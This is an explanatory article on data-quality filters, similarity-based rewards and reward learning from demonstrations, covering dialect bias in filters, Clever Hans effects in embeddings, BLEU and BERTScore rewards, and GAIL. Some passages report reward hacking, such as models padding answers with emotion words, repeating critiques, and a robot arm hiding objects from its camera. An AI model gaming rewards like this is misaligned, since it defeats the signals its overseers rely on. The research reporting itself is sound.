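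The size of the dialect effect is uncertain because the classifier that identified the documents' dialect was unreliable. It was developed on tweets, and when speakers of African American Language checked its labels in another web corpus, they found features of the dialect in only 23% of the texts it had labeled with the highest confidence. Many of the mislabeled texts were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which a quality filter should reject. Such lists might also explain the Wikipedia exceptions, since encyclopedia articles are full of names. The documents in white English were also about 50% longer, so length may account for some of the difference.

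### What the filter discards from the curated set

The usual justification for these filters is that engineers would train on the curated set itself if it were large enough, and that the filter finds more text like it. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this by filtering RedPajama-V2, a web crawl, with five curated sets. For each set, they trained models with 350 million parameters on various fractions of the crawl, always with enough text to avoid repetition. They measured the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and their loss on the curated set, which is lower when a model predicts the text better.

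Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy. The exception was a curated set of mathematical web pages, where accuracy fell again at the strictest settings, perhaps because the selected pages were too specialized. For every curated set except ARC-Easy, mild filtering lowered the loss, but strict filtering raised it again. With two of the sets, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, strict filtering produced models that predicted the curated text worse than a model trained on the whole crawl.

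If a model learns the distribution of the kept pages perfectly, its average loss on the curated set is

H(p_ex) + KL(p_ex ‖ p_kept).

The first term is the entropy of the curated set, which doesn't depend on the filter. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the kept pages' distribution matches the curated one. So when the loss rises, the kept pages have become less like the curated set.

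The earlier example of long and correct answers shows how this can happen. Suppose a filter keeps the top-scoring 30% of the original pool. Long correct answers (18% of the pool) score highest, followed by long wrong ones (12%), so the filter keeps only these two groups. None of the kept answers are short, although 20% of the exemplars were. Of the kept answers, 40% are wrong, compared with 10% of the exemplars.

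In general, the filter keeps the items whose likelihood ratio r is at least some cutoff τ. Since p_pool = p_ex/r, the distribution of the kept items is

p_kept(x) ∝ p_ex(x)/r(x) if r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

The filter removes the part of the curated set with a ratio below τ, which is the part that most resembles ordinary web text. It therefore selects from the curated set as well as from the crawl.

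To check this explanation, the researchers ranked the documents in KnowledgePile by filter score and split them into ten equal bands. As filtering became stricter, the models' loss fell steadily on the top band and rose sharply on the bottom band. Averaging the loss across all ten bands gave the U-shaped curve.

### Importance resampling

*Importance resampling* does imitate the curated set. It draws each item from the pool with probability proportional to r instead of applying a cutoff. Because p_pool · r = p_ex, the sample has the same distribution as the curated set if the estimated ratios are right and the pool contains every kind of curated item. In the example, short correct answers make up 42% of the pool and have a ratio of 0.18/0.42, so they make up 18% of the sample, the same share as in the curated set.

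Nait Saada and colleagues compared filtering with CRISP, a version of importance resampling that groups the crawl into clusters. They used 4,096 clusters to match OpenOrca, a broad collection of instructions and answers, and 260,000 to match ARC-Easy. Models trained on the resampled text predicted the curated sets well. They also answered more ARC-Easy questions correctly than models trained on filtered text when the curated set was ARC-Easy, but with OpenOrca, the models trained on filtered text were more accurate, even though that text was less like OpenOrca.

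### Why the side effect can help

The researchers think this happens because curated sets have flaws too. The crawl contains a lot of noisy text, so curated documents that resemble it are probably worse than average, and discarding them improves the set. Two results support this. The higher-scoring bands of KnowledgePile were closer to ARC-Easy in the embedding. And when the researchers fine-tuned a larger model on the top band alone, its ARC-Easy accuracy improved, while the same amount of training on the whole set didn't help.

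They also argue that filtering can beat training on curated text even when there is plenty of it. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the crawl and treated this much larger collection as a new curated set. Then they trained a second filter on it and kept the top 1% of pages. A model trained on this 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the 20%. However, the "curated set" was itself filtered web text, so the result shows that a second, stricter round of filtering helped. It is weaker evidence about writing that people have selected with care.

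These filters do improve benchmark scores, and the DCLM results support this at larger scales. But stricter filtering does not always help. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) describes 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on equal amounts of text selected by GPT-3-style filters of different strengths, and Gururangan and colleagues cite it as evidence that aggressive filtering can lower performance. The best curated set also varies by benchmark.

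The text that people judge to be well written is also not always the most useful for training. DCLM collected judgments from 16 graduate students and professors on about 500 documents, with three judgments per document. One filter, which asked a language model whether each document was helpful, agreed with the majority unusually well (an AUC of about 0.82). But models trained on its selections scored about 28.5, while models trained on the selections of several simple classifiers that agreed less with people scored more than 31.

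Nait Saada and colleagues propose another test of quality. If one set of text is cleaner than another, training on the clean set might improve predictions even on the dirty one, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by scrambling the words in some documents, but it failed when they used the filter's scores. Models trained on middle-scoring pages predicted the top 5% of pages better than models trained on that top 5%. They conclude that the score mostly tracks similarity in style or subject, and that filtering is useful mainly for removing bad text rather than finding a small "golden" subset.

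Benchmark gains also can't rule out the losses the audits found. Deas and colleagues note that the usual benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American Language, so a filter could remove nearly all of it without lowering the scores.

### Length and formatting

The rebuilt GPT-3 filter gave higher scores to longer articles, but a filter trained on OpenOrca gave higher scores to shorter documents. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than those in RedPajama-V2, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that the classifier used shortness as a sign of quality. A filter trained on KnowledgePile did not show this preference.

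They first tried to correct this by changing the mix of lengths in the OpenOrca sample, but the bias persisted. It disappeared only when they chose crawled documents whose lengths matched OpenOrca's. The same thing happened in the worked example, where length lost its weight once long answers were equally common in both sets.

Finding a matching sample is harder when nobody knows which feature is responsible. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic documents and used it to rank French ones. Its ranking correlated at 0.88 with that of a classifier trained on French. A model trained on its French selections averaged 41.5% on a group of benchmarks, slightly above the 40.9% for a model trained on the French classifier's selections. The researchers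 can't tell whether their classifiers recognize good content across languages or respond to formatting that the curated sets share, such as Wikipedia markup and instruction templates.

They also tried replacing the random web pages in the comparison set with pages that an earlier classifier had ranked between the 50th and 75th percentiles. Random pages include so much spam and broken text that a classifier can succeed by detecting fluency alone, while the replacements were typically fluent but not very informative. In French, this raised average accuracy from 40.9% to 41.7%. The gain may be partly luck, since changing only the random sample used to train a classifier also produced a 0.8-point shift.

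### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia style

A direct way to test for a style preference is to change a page's style but keep its content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, did this with 100,000 random pages from FineWeb. They instructed a language model to restructure each page in the style of Wikipedia while preserving its information. They then scored both versions with three filters, including the one used to build FineWeb-Edu.

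These filters learn from more than approved examples. For FineWeb-Edu, a large language model graded sample pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and a small model learned to reproduce the grades. Its training data therefore include low grades as well as high ones. All three filters still scored the rewritten pages higher.

| Filter | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that rose from 2 or below to the usual cutoff of 3 |
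| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but the detailed results give 6%. In a further test, FineWeb-Edu's average score rose in all 26 subject areas. Some of the increase may be legitimate, since the rewriting could have removed menus and clutter that make a page less useful to a learner. The language model may also have altered some content despite its instructions.

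Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to grade 100 documents by the same written criteria as the language model, to find out where the high scores came from. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower. The researchers conclude that much of the problem starts with the language model's grades, which the small filter learns to copy. If the language model gives higher grades to an encyclopedic style, adding more graded examples of bad pages would not remove the preference.

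The comparison with the students only partly supports this. The researchers chose documents whose filter scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. The students' lower average could also mean that they were stricter about everything. To isolate the style preference, the students and the language model would both have to grade the original and rewritten versions of the same pages, so that the increases in their scores could be compared.

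## Scoring outputs by similarity to chosen examples

The text quality filters learned a score by comparing curated writing with a web crawl. A program can also rank items without training a classifier. It embeds the chosen examples and the candidates with a pretrained network, then ranks the candidates by how close they are to the examples. Engineers use such scores to find faulty products, choose audiences for advertisements, and reward language models for answers that resemble an approved one.

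### From embeddings to a score

Let φ(x) be the embedding of item x. The usual measures of closeness are the distance ‖u − v‖ between two embeddings and their cosine,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If every embedding has length 1, then ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), and both measures give the same ranking. With exemplars e₁ to eₙ, a candidate's score is usually one of the following:

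- nearest exemplar: maxᵢ cos(φ(x), φ(eᵢ))
- average exemplar: (1/n) · Σ cos(φ(x), φ(eᵢ))

For embeddings of length 1, the average score equals φ(x)·m, where m is the mean of the exemplars' embeddings. It therefore compares every candidate with a single composite, which may not resemble any exemplar. The nearest-exemplar score avoids this, but one badly chosen exemplar gives everything near it a high score. The ImageNet-based detector that Hoshen describes averages the distances to the two nearest exemplars, which is a compromise between the two scores.

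PatchCore, a widely used inspection method, applies the nearest-exemplar rule to small patches of an image. It stores patch embeddings uⱼ from images of sound products, and gives a new image the anomaly score

maxₖ minⱼ ‖φₖ(x) − uⱼ‖,

where φₖ(x) is the embedding of its patch k. One patch unlike anything in the store is enough to flag the product.

*RLNVR* (2025) uses the rule as a reward for writing posts. The new post's cosine similarity to each past post is multiplied by that past post's success, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward is the largest product. A copy of the most successful post therefore gets the highest possible reward. The formula also rewards similarity to that post's subject and phrasing, whether or not they made it successful.

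### The exchange rate between features

Suppose a scoring method uses two features, length and number of factual errors. An approved answer has 300 words and no errors. Candidate A has 310 words and three errors, and candidate B has 340 words and none.

| Unit of length | Distance of A | Distance of B | Nearer candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 word | √(10² + 3²) = 10.4 | 40 | A |
| 100 words | √(0.1² + 3²) = 3.0 | 0.4 | B |

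The unit of length determines how many words of difference count as much as one error. In the first row it is one word, and in the second it is 100. The ranking switches when the unit is about 13 words. If none of the exemplars contains an error, they can't show how many words an error should count for. Density scores depend on the choice of coordinates in the same way.

A property that strongly affects many of the numbers in a learned embedding counts for more in every comparison. The network's earlier training determines which properties do this, and nobody directly sets how much each property counts.

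### X-rays matched by printed text

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined what several such networks treat as similar. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, as BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* notes. (BIFOLD is a Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work.)

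One of the networks was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images. CLIP itself learned to match images with their captions. The researchers used PubMedCLIP to build a COVID-19 detector from two collections of chest X-rays. One came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and predated the pandemic, so all its images were negative. The other, hosted on GitHub, combined many sources and had 342 positive and 193 negative images.

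The detector was a linear classifier, whose output has the form

f(x) = Σ αᵢ · φ(x)·φ(xᵢ) + θ.

This is a weighted sum of similarities to the training images xᵢ, so the detector's output depends on what those similarities measure. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative images, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH test image correctly, but it labeled 40% of the 25 GitHub negatives as COVID. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

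To find the cause, the researchers used BiLRP, a technique that divides the similarity of two images among pairs of regions, one from each image. It first applies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to each image, working backward through the network to divide each number in the embedding among the regions that produced it. Then, for each pair of regions, it multiplies the two regions' shares of each number and adds up the products.

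Suppose one of these numbers is 3 in the first X-ray, with 2 coming from a printed label and 1 from the lungs. In the second X-ray it is 4, with 3 from the label and 1 from the lungs. This number adds 3 × 4 = 12 to the similarity, of which 2 × 3 = 6 comes from the pair of labels and only 1 × 1 = 1 from the pair of lungs.

In the pairs of COVID X-rays the researchers show, the similarity came from text-like annotations. The detector also treated annotations in the upper right corner, common in the NIH images, as evidence against COVID. Negative GitHub images had different annotations, so the detector often classified them as positive. BiLRP revealed the problem without information about which collection each image came from.

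The training data probably contributed, since the NIH collection had no positive images. The researchers report no repair for PubMedCLIP, so the evidence that text caused the errors is less direct than if removing the text had fixed them.

### Garbage trucks and fish

A test on photographs gives more direct evidence. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the lower left corner of both. The researchers trained classifiers on CLIP's embeddings to recognize eight kinds of truck, then added a similar logo to every test image. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and 55% of the errors were other trucks misclassified as garbage trucks.

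The logo lowered the accuracy of SimCLR and Barlow Twins by at most 0.3 percentage points. These networks learn by matching two altered crops of the same picture. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the difference from CLIP to how the networks learned. Text inside a picture often helps CLIP match the picture with the right caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn from crops, which easily lose a logo in the corner.

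SimCLR and Barlow Twins had a different problem, which was that they matched the people in pictures of people holding fish. On a rebalanced set of fish pictures that all included people, Barlow Twins' accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6%, and SimCLR's from 82.2% to 78.6%. But SimCLR did no better on pictures without people (78.4%), so its lower accuracy is weak evidence that relying on the people did harm. The evidence is stronger for Barlow Twins, which scored 81.1% on pictures without people.

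### A fault detector that depended on noise

Kauffmann and colleagues also studied D2Neighbors, a fault detector that compares images pixel by pixel. With N images uⱼ of sound products, its anomaly score is

o(x) = −(1/γ) · log[(1/N) · Σ exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²)].

This is a soft version of the squared distance to the nearest exemplar, and γ controls how much the farther ones count. They tested it on five products for which it already worked well: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. They measured performance with F1, which is high only if the detector catches most defects and most of the products it flags are defective.

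They then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs. The original method kept some pixels and dropped the rest, which left a lot of fine-grained noise, while the new one smoothed neighboring pixels together. After the switch, D2Neighbors' F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%.

A simplified example shows how cleaner images can hide defects. Suppose noise adds 50 to every product's squared distance from the exemplars and a defect adds 20. A threshold of 60 then separates sound products (50) from defective ones (70). If smoothing cuts the noise to 30, defective products score 50 and pass. A lower threshold would fix this, but real noise varies between images, so a defective product with little noise can also score lower than a sound one with more.

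The researchers traced the noise by splitting each anomaly score by spatial frequency, from broad areas of shade to fine grain. They converted each image to frequencies and back before it reached the detector, which left the image unchanged but let them calculate how much each frequency added to the distance. True defects were mostly in the middle frequencies. The high frequencies came from harmless details such as the stripes in wood and the bristles of a toothbrush.

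To fix this, they blurred every image before passing it to the detector, in both training and use. The table gives the average F1 for PatchCore and for three versions of D2Neighbors, each of which sums a different power of the pixel differences.

| Detector | Original images | Better resizing | Original images, with blur | Better resizing, with blur |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
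| D2Neighbors, squares | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The power also determines how much widespread small differences count relative to concentrated large ones. Suppose noise changes 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each and a defect changes 10 pixels by 0.5 each. With absolute differences, the noise adds 100 to the distance and the defect adds 5. With squares, the noise adds 1 and the defect 2.5, and with fourth powers, the noise adds 0.0001 and the defect 0.625. This fits the table, where losses are smaller for higher powers.

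PatchCore's performance dropped mainly on toothbrushes, where its F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.64 without the blur. The researchers suspect that after smoothing, thin bent bristles no longer showed up in its embeddings. Blurring worked well for all five products, but the test conditions suited it, because the new resizing method removed the same high frequencies as the blur. Blurring could fail on products whose defects are finer than the blur.

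### Removing a feature from the comparison

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired CLIP by deleting the early-layer feature maps that responded most to text. With ten removed, the truck classifier was 85.0% accurate with or without the added logo. With twenty removed, the logo still had no effect, but accuracy fell to 81.2%, so the deletion had begun to remove useful information too.

Deleting a feature works less well when many other features are correlated with it. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool took a list of people from an advertiser and found other users who resembled them. In a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, the company agreed to offer a modified version for housing, job and credit advertisements. This version, Special Ad Audiences, did not use attributes such as age, gender and ZIP code. Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues gave both tools lists skewed by gender, age or race.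 The modified tool still produced skewed audiences, and for gender and age the skew was often close to the original tool's.

Suppose a list contains only women, and the tool ignores gender but records ten other traits, each of which 60% of women and 40% of men have. Suppose also that the traits are independent within each gender. The dot product with the average list member then ranks people by how many of the ten traits they have. In a population that is half women, 93% of the people with eight or more traits are women. The tool favors women because the ten traits together indicate gender much better than any one of them does.

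In June 2022, Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a housing discrimination case with the US Department of Justice. It agreed to retire Special Ad Audiences by the end of that year and to build a system that would reduce demographic disparities in who sees housing advertisements. That approach measures skew in the outcome instead of relying on removing inputs.

### Rewards for resembling a reference answer

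For language models, the exemplar is often a single reference answer to the same question. The oldest widely used score for this is BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation:

BLEU = BP · exp(¼ · Σ log pₙ), for n = 1 to 4.

Here pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. The brevity penalty BP is 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is exp(1 − r/c), where c is the number of words in the candidate and r is the number in the reference.

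Suppose the reference is "the capital of Australia is Canberra". The wrong answer "the capital of Australia is Sydney" shares 5/6 of its words, 4/5 of its word pairs, 3/4 of its triples and 2/3 of its four-word sequences with the reference, for a BLEU score of 0.76. The correct answer "Canberra is the capital of Australia" scores only 0.56, because its different word order leaves fewer matching sequences.

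BLEU works better than this example suggests. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested it on pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared. With five reference answers from strong language models, BLEU's choice matched the users' 74.2% of the time, slightly less often than the choices of two large reward models did. Always choosing the longer answer matched the users' choice 65.1% of the time.

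They then used BLEU as the reward in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The table shows results for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The benchmark score is the average of four tests in which another language model judged the answers. Markdown is a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type.

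| Training | Benchmark score | Average length in tokens | Answers with Markdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 40.0 | 947 | 48% |
| GRPO with a reward model | 45.9 | 554 | 91% |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 686 | 71% |

The untrained model scored 34.3, and random rewards raised this only to 35.3, so BLEU provided useful information. The BLEU-trained model did better than the other two on two of three tests of factual accuracy, and about as well as the reward-model version on the third. However, supervised fine-tuning on the same references reached 45.8 when it ran for as many steps as GRPO. Training with BLEU was an effective way to use the references, but it had no clear advantage over imitating them directly.

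The results also depended on the source of the references. In a smaller experiment, the model scored 42.4 with references from Claude but only 34.6 with references from Gemini, about the same as without training. Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens, while training capped the model's answers at 512, so most answers would have been too short to avoid the brevity penalty. This may partly explain the low score.

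Some learned habits did not come from the references. After BLEU training, the 7-billion-parameter model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", and a smaller model began 52% that way. Fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency from the models' original training.

### Embedding-based rewards

Scores based on embeddings should handle paraphrases better. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) bases its reward on the cosine similarity s between the embeddings of an answer and its reference, so different wordings of the same meaning can earn similar rewards. The reward is zero up to a threshold τ and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) above it.

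BERTScore compares a candidate text with a reference text token by token. It embeds each token in its context and computes the cosine similarity between candidate and reference tokens (*Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, 2026). Precision averages each candidate token's best match in the reference, recall averages each reference token's best match in the candidate, and the score is their harmonic mean.

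These embeddings place related things close together even when the difference between them decides whether an answer is right. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) gives the example of "New York City" and "Los Angeles", which have high embedding similarity. In its comparison, a score based on matching words worked better than the embedding-based scores.

An output may also have a high cosine similarity to the chosen examples because of features that all answers share. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) found that explanations generally had high cosine similarity to each other, so its reward corrects for the average embedding of a random set of explanations. The random set serves as a comparison distribution, much like the pool in a likelihood ratio.

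*Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports worse results than the BLEU study. The team trained Qwen2.5 models with BERTScore or with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 rated the untrained 3-billion-parameter model at 3.59, the BERTScore version at 3.49 and the ROUGE-L version at 3.37. For a model half that size, BERTScore training lowered the rating from 3.21 to 2.47. Human raters saw little difference between the trained and untrained 3-billion-parameter models, but they noted generic and sometimes repetitive answers.

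The two studies are hard to compare. Li and colleagues started with models already trained extensively to follow instructions, which left less to gain. Many of their references were casual Reddit answers, and imitating the references directly gave even worse results.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two answers, rewards of 0.800 and 0.801 therefore have the same effect as rewards of 0.2 and 0.9. When all the answers score about the same, any small surface feature that separates them can strongly influence training. This counts against Li and colleagues' suggestion that the similarity scores varied too little to guide training.

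Their reward model, PrefBERT, also compares an answer with a reference, but it learned to do so from human ratings of good and bad answers. Training the 3-billion-parameter model with PrefBERT raised its GPT-4 rating to 3.98 and its human rating from 3.21 to 3.36. This suggests that the ratings helped PrefBERT learn which differences from a reference matter, and that the reference was not the main problem.

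### Gaming the overlap

Rewards based on recall measure how much of the reference an answer covers, so they don't penalize extra material. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions in videos. Its reward ignored synonyms, and each extra word was another chance to match, so the model produced long lists of emotion words. The researchers added a length penalty.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar problem with a model that criticizes answers. When the model was rewarded for recall of the points in human critiques, it wrote too many critiques and did worse on benchmarks. The researchers switched to a score that also counted precision, but after longer training the model repeated identical critiques. They then had to instruct the language model computing similarity to check for repetition first.

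Improving one measure of similarity does not necessarily improve others. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) found that training on any one overlap score gave the best results on that score, but usually worse results on the others. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a model reconstructed texts from another model's internal activations. Training it to prefer reconstructions with high BERTScores left the average BERTScore almost unchanged, and the reconstructions preserved slightly less of the gist and detail. Directly rewarding correct gist or detail improved both but lowered BERTScore.

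### Ranking answers against one teacher answer

A language model can also judge similarity itself. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, use this approach to train a small "student" model that an organization runs on its own computers. For each question, a stronger "teacher" model writes one answer, called the anchor. The student first learns to imitate these anchors. It then writes several candidate answers of its own and scores each one, using the anchor as a reference for correctness and style.

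Let sₖ be the student's score for candidate k and s* its score for the anchor. With rₖ = sₖ − s*, the candidate's share of the training target is proportional to

σ(γrₖ) · exp(rₖ/τ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and γ and τ control how sharply the target favors high scores. Training adjusts the student's relative probabilities for the candidates toward these shares, with a penalty for moving too far from the imitation stage. Low-scoring candidates keep a small share because they may be correct answers that differ from the anchor.

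The teacher writes one answer per question and never grades the student's candidates. With eight candidates per question, this takes one-eighth as many teacher calls as grading each candidate. Kou and colleagues report that on writing, mathematics and image captioning, the method outperformed both plain imitation and training with the teacher as judge.

They also prove that a candidate with a higher score always gets a larger share. This guarantees that the target preserves the student's own ranking, but that ranking may not reflect quality. Suppose γ = τ = 1, and the student gives r = −1 to a wrong answer in the teacher's style and r = −2 to a correct answer in a different style. The wrong answer then gets about six times the correct answer's share of the target. The student could produce this ranking while following its instructions correctly, because they make style part of the standard.

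## Reward models learned from demonstrations

BLEU and BERTScore can only score answers to questions that have a reference answer. A reward model trained on many demonstrations can also score answers to other questions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* builds such a model by inferring a reward under which the demonstrated behavior is good. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and learns behavior from it.) Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that a learned reward is often more useful than a copy of the behavior, for instance if the learner has to outperform people or work in a new environment.

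### Many rewards fit the same behavior

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out that a constant reward fits any behavior. If every answer earns the same reward, every answer is optimal, including the demonstrated ones. Early methods therefore selected the reward under which the demonstrator outperforms other policies by the widest margin. Most later methods assume that the demonstrator is *noisily rational*, choosing each course of action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value.

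Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since adding a constant to a reward or doubling it leaves the ranking unchanged. Observing an optimal demonstrator in enough different environments can resolve much of the rest. But people aren't optimal, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that a worse ambiguity remains if nobody knows how the demonstrator deviates from optimal behavior. They describe a demonstrator by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward into behavior, including mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, π = p(R).

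Suppose a writer's answers are always correct and long. A reasonable account is that the writer wants to be correct and is long-winded by habit. These three accounts predict exactly the same answers:

- The writer wants nothing, and the planner produces these answers whatever the reward is.
- The reward is 1 for doing what the writer in fact does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
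- The reward is the negative of that one, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Choosing the simplest account does not rule out the three odd ones, even though they seem contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that produces π must contain about as much information as π itself, so no pair can be much simpler than π. The three odd accounts are close to that minimum because they add only a few instructions to a description of π. An account that separates the writer's goals from their habits has to specify more, so it is probably longer. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so every account has a rival that is about as simple and has the opposite reward.

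The argument is only partly formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the reasonable account is short. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but argue that the account won't be short in any reasonable language. They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about goals or planning that it can't learn from any amount of observation.

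One way to infer a reward from demonstrations is to assume that the writers are noisily rational, but this treats their habits as preferences. If the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward, then r equals the logarithm of that probability plus a constant. In the worked example, 72% of the exemplars were long and correct and 18% were short and correct. The inferred reward is therefore log(0.72/0.18) = 1.39 higher for a long correct answer than for a short correct one, even if the writers never cared about length.

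### Adversarial imitation

Inferring a reward and then training a policy on it is an indirect way to imitate a demonstrator. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) proved that if the reward is inferred without any restrictions, the resulting policy has exactly the demonstrator's *occupancy measure*, which describes how often a policy ends up in each situation and takes each action there.

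Exact matching is useless with a limited number of demonstrations, because the policy could never do anything that happened not to appear in them. Ho and Ermon's method, known as GAIL, instead penalizes differences smoothly by means of a discriminator. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the training loop:

1. The current policy attempts the task, and the program records its attempts.
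2. The discriminator takes a training step to get better at telling these attempts from the demonstrations.
3. The policy takes a small reinforcement learning step, with a higher reward for behavior that the discriminator mistakes for a demonstration. A bonus for randomness keeps its behavior varied.
4. The loop starts again with the updated policy.

The comparison distribution is thus the policy's own behavior, which changes in every round. If the policy matches the demonstrator perfectly, the likelihood ratio is 1 everywhere, so the ideal discriminator always outputs ½. The learned reward is then constant, like the one Ng and Russell warned about. A GAIL discriminator is therefore a training signal for a particular stage of the policy, not a lasting measure of good behavior.

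### When the policy starts to succeed

The objective gives the discriminator credit for any difference it finds between the demonstrations and the policy's attempts, relevant or not. This does little harm early in training, because a robot arm that flails at random is easy to tell from one that lifts a block. Later, many of the policy's attempts succeed, but the objective still treats them all as negative examples. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that the discriminator then relies on features unrelated to the task, such as lighting. The reward becomes low for everything the policy does, and learning stalls.

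Earlier remedies limited the discriminator's capacity or distorted its input images. Xu and Denil instead changed the objective, treating the demonstrations as successes and the policy's attempts as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures. They trained the discriminator with the non-negative loss of Kiryo and colleagues.

An ideal classifier would produce almost the same ranking with the positive-unlabeled loss as with GAIL's. At each item, the positive-unlabeled loss is lowest when the output is η times the likelihood ratio, capped at 1, where η is the assumed share of successes among the attempts. The ranking therefore differs from GAIL's only in ties at the cap. The benefit comes from the constraint that the estimated loss on failures can't be negative. A discriminator that separates the two sets by lighting alone, accepting every demonstration and no attempt, would violate this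 constraint, as would a network that memorizes its exemplars. Training then pushes the discriminator toward accepting a share of the attempts close to η.

Xu and Denil tested the method on three simulated tasks with camera images as the discriminator's input. In the easiest task, making a two-legged figure walk, every method came close to the expert. In a task where a robot arm had to lift a banana-shaped object, plain GAIL failed from the start. GAIL with heavily distorted images did better, and the positive-unlabeled version learned faster and nearly matched the expert. In the hardest task, stacking one cube on another, the positive-unlabeled version beat GAIL by a wide margin but fell short of the expert.

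They also tested the discriminators on demonstrations held out from training. During training on the lifting task, GAIL's discriminator accepted fewer and fewer of them, so it had memorized its own demonstrations instead of learning to recognize success. The positive-unlabeled discriminator accepted all of them throughout and still rejected known failures. In another test, the background objects in the demonstrations had different shapes from those the policy encountered, so the discriminator could easily use them to tell demonstrations from the policy's behavior. The positive-unlabeled version again did better than GAIL.

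The method needs a value for η, but no single value can be right throughout training, because the share of successes rises as the policy improves. Xu and Denil chose a fixed value by trial. In the lifting task, a low value made the discriminator reject everything and a high one made it accept everything, while 0.5 worked best. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) also fixes η at 0.5. η sets only how many attempts should count as successes. Xu and Denil acknowledge that which attempts count depends on the classifier's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favor some groupings over others.

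The same loss can also limit a reward model learned from scored examples. In one of Xu and Denil's runs, an arm trained to lift an object dropped it but kept earning a high reward because its gripper had moved out of the camera's view. In another run, the arm hid all the objects from the camera. Xu and Denil trained a second discriminator with the scored states as exemplars and the policy's states as the unlabeled pool, and set the reward to zero wherever this discriminator's output was 0.5 or less. In the lifting run, the reward then dropped to zero as soon as the gripper left the camera's view.

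### Authorship as a cue

For language models, the demonstrations usually come from people or a stronger model, so a discriminator can identify them by recognizing the author. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, warn that a typical choice of verbs or a response format can affect such a reward much more than quality does.

They solve this by dropping the demonstrations from the discriminator's training data. They first fine-tune the model on the demonstrations, then use the fine-tuned model's answers as positive examples and the original model's answers as negative ones, so both sets come from nearly the same network. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), which for an ideal discriminator is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

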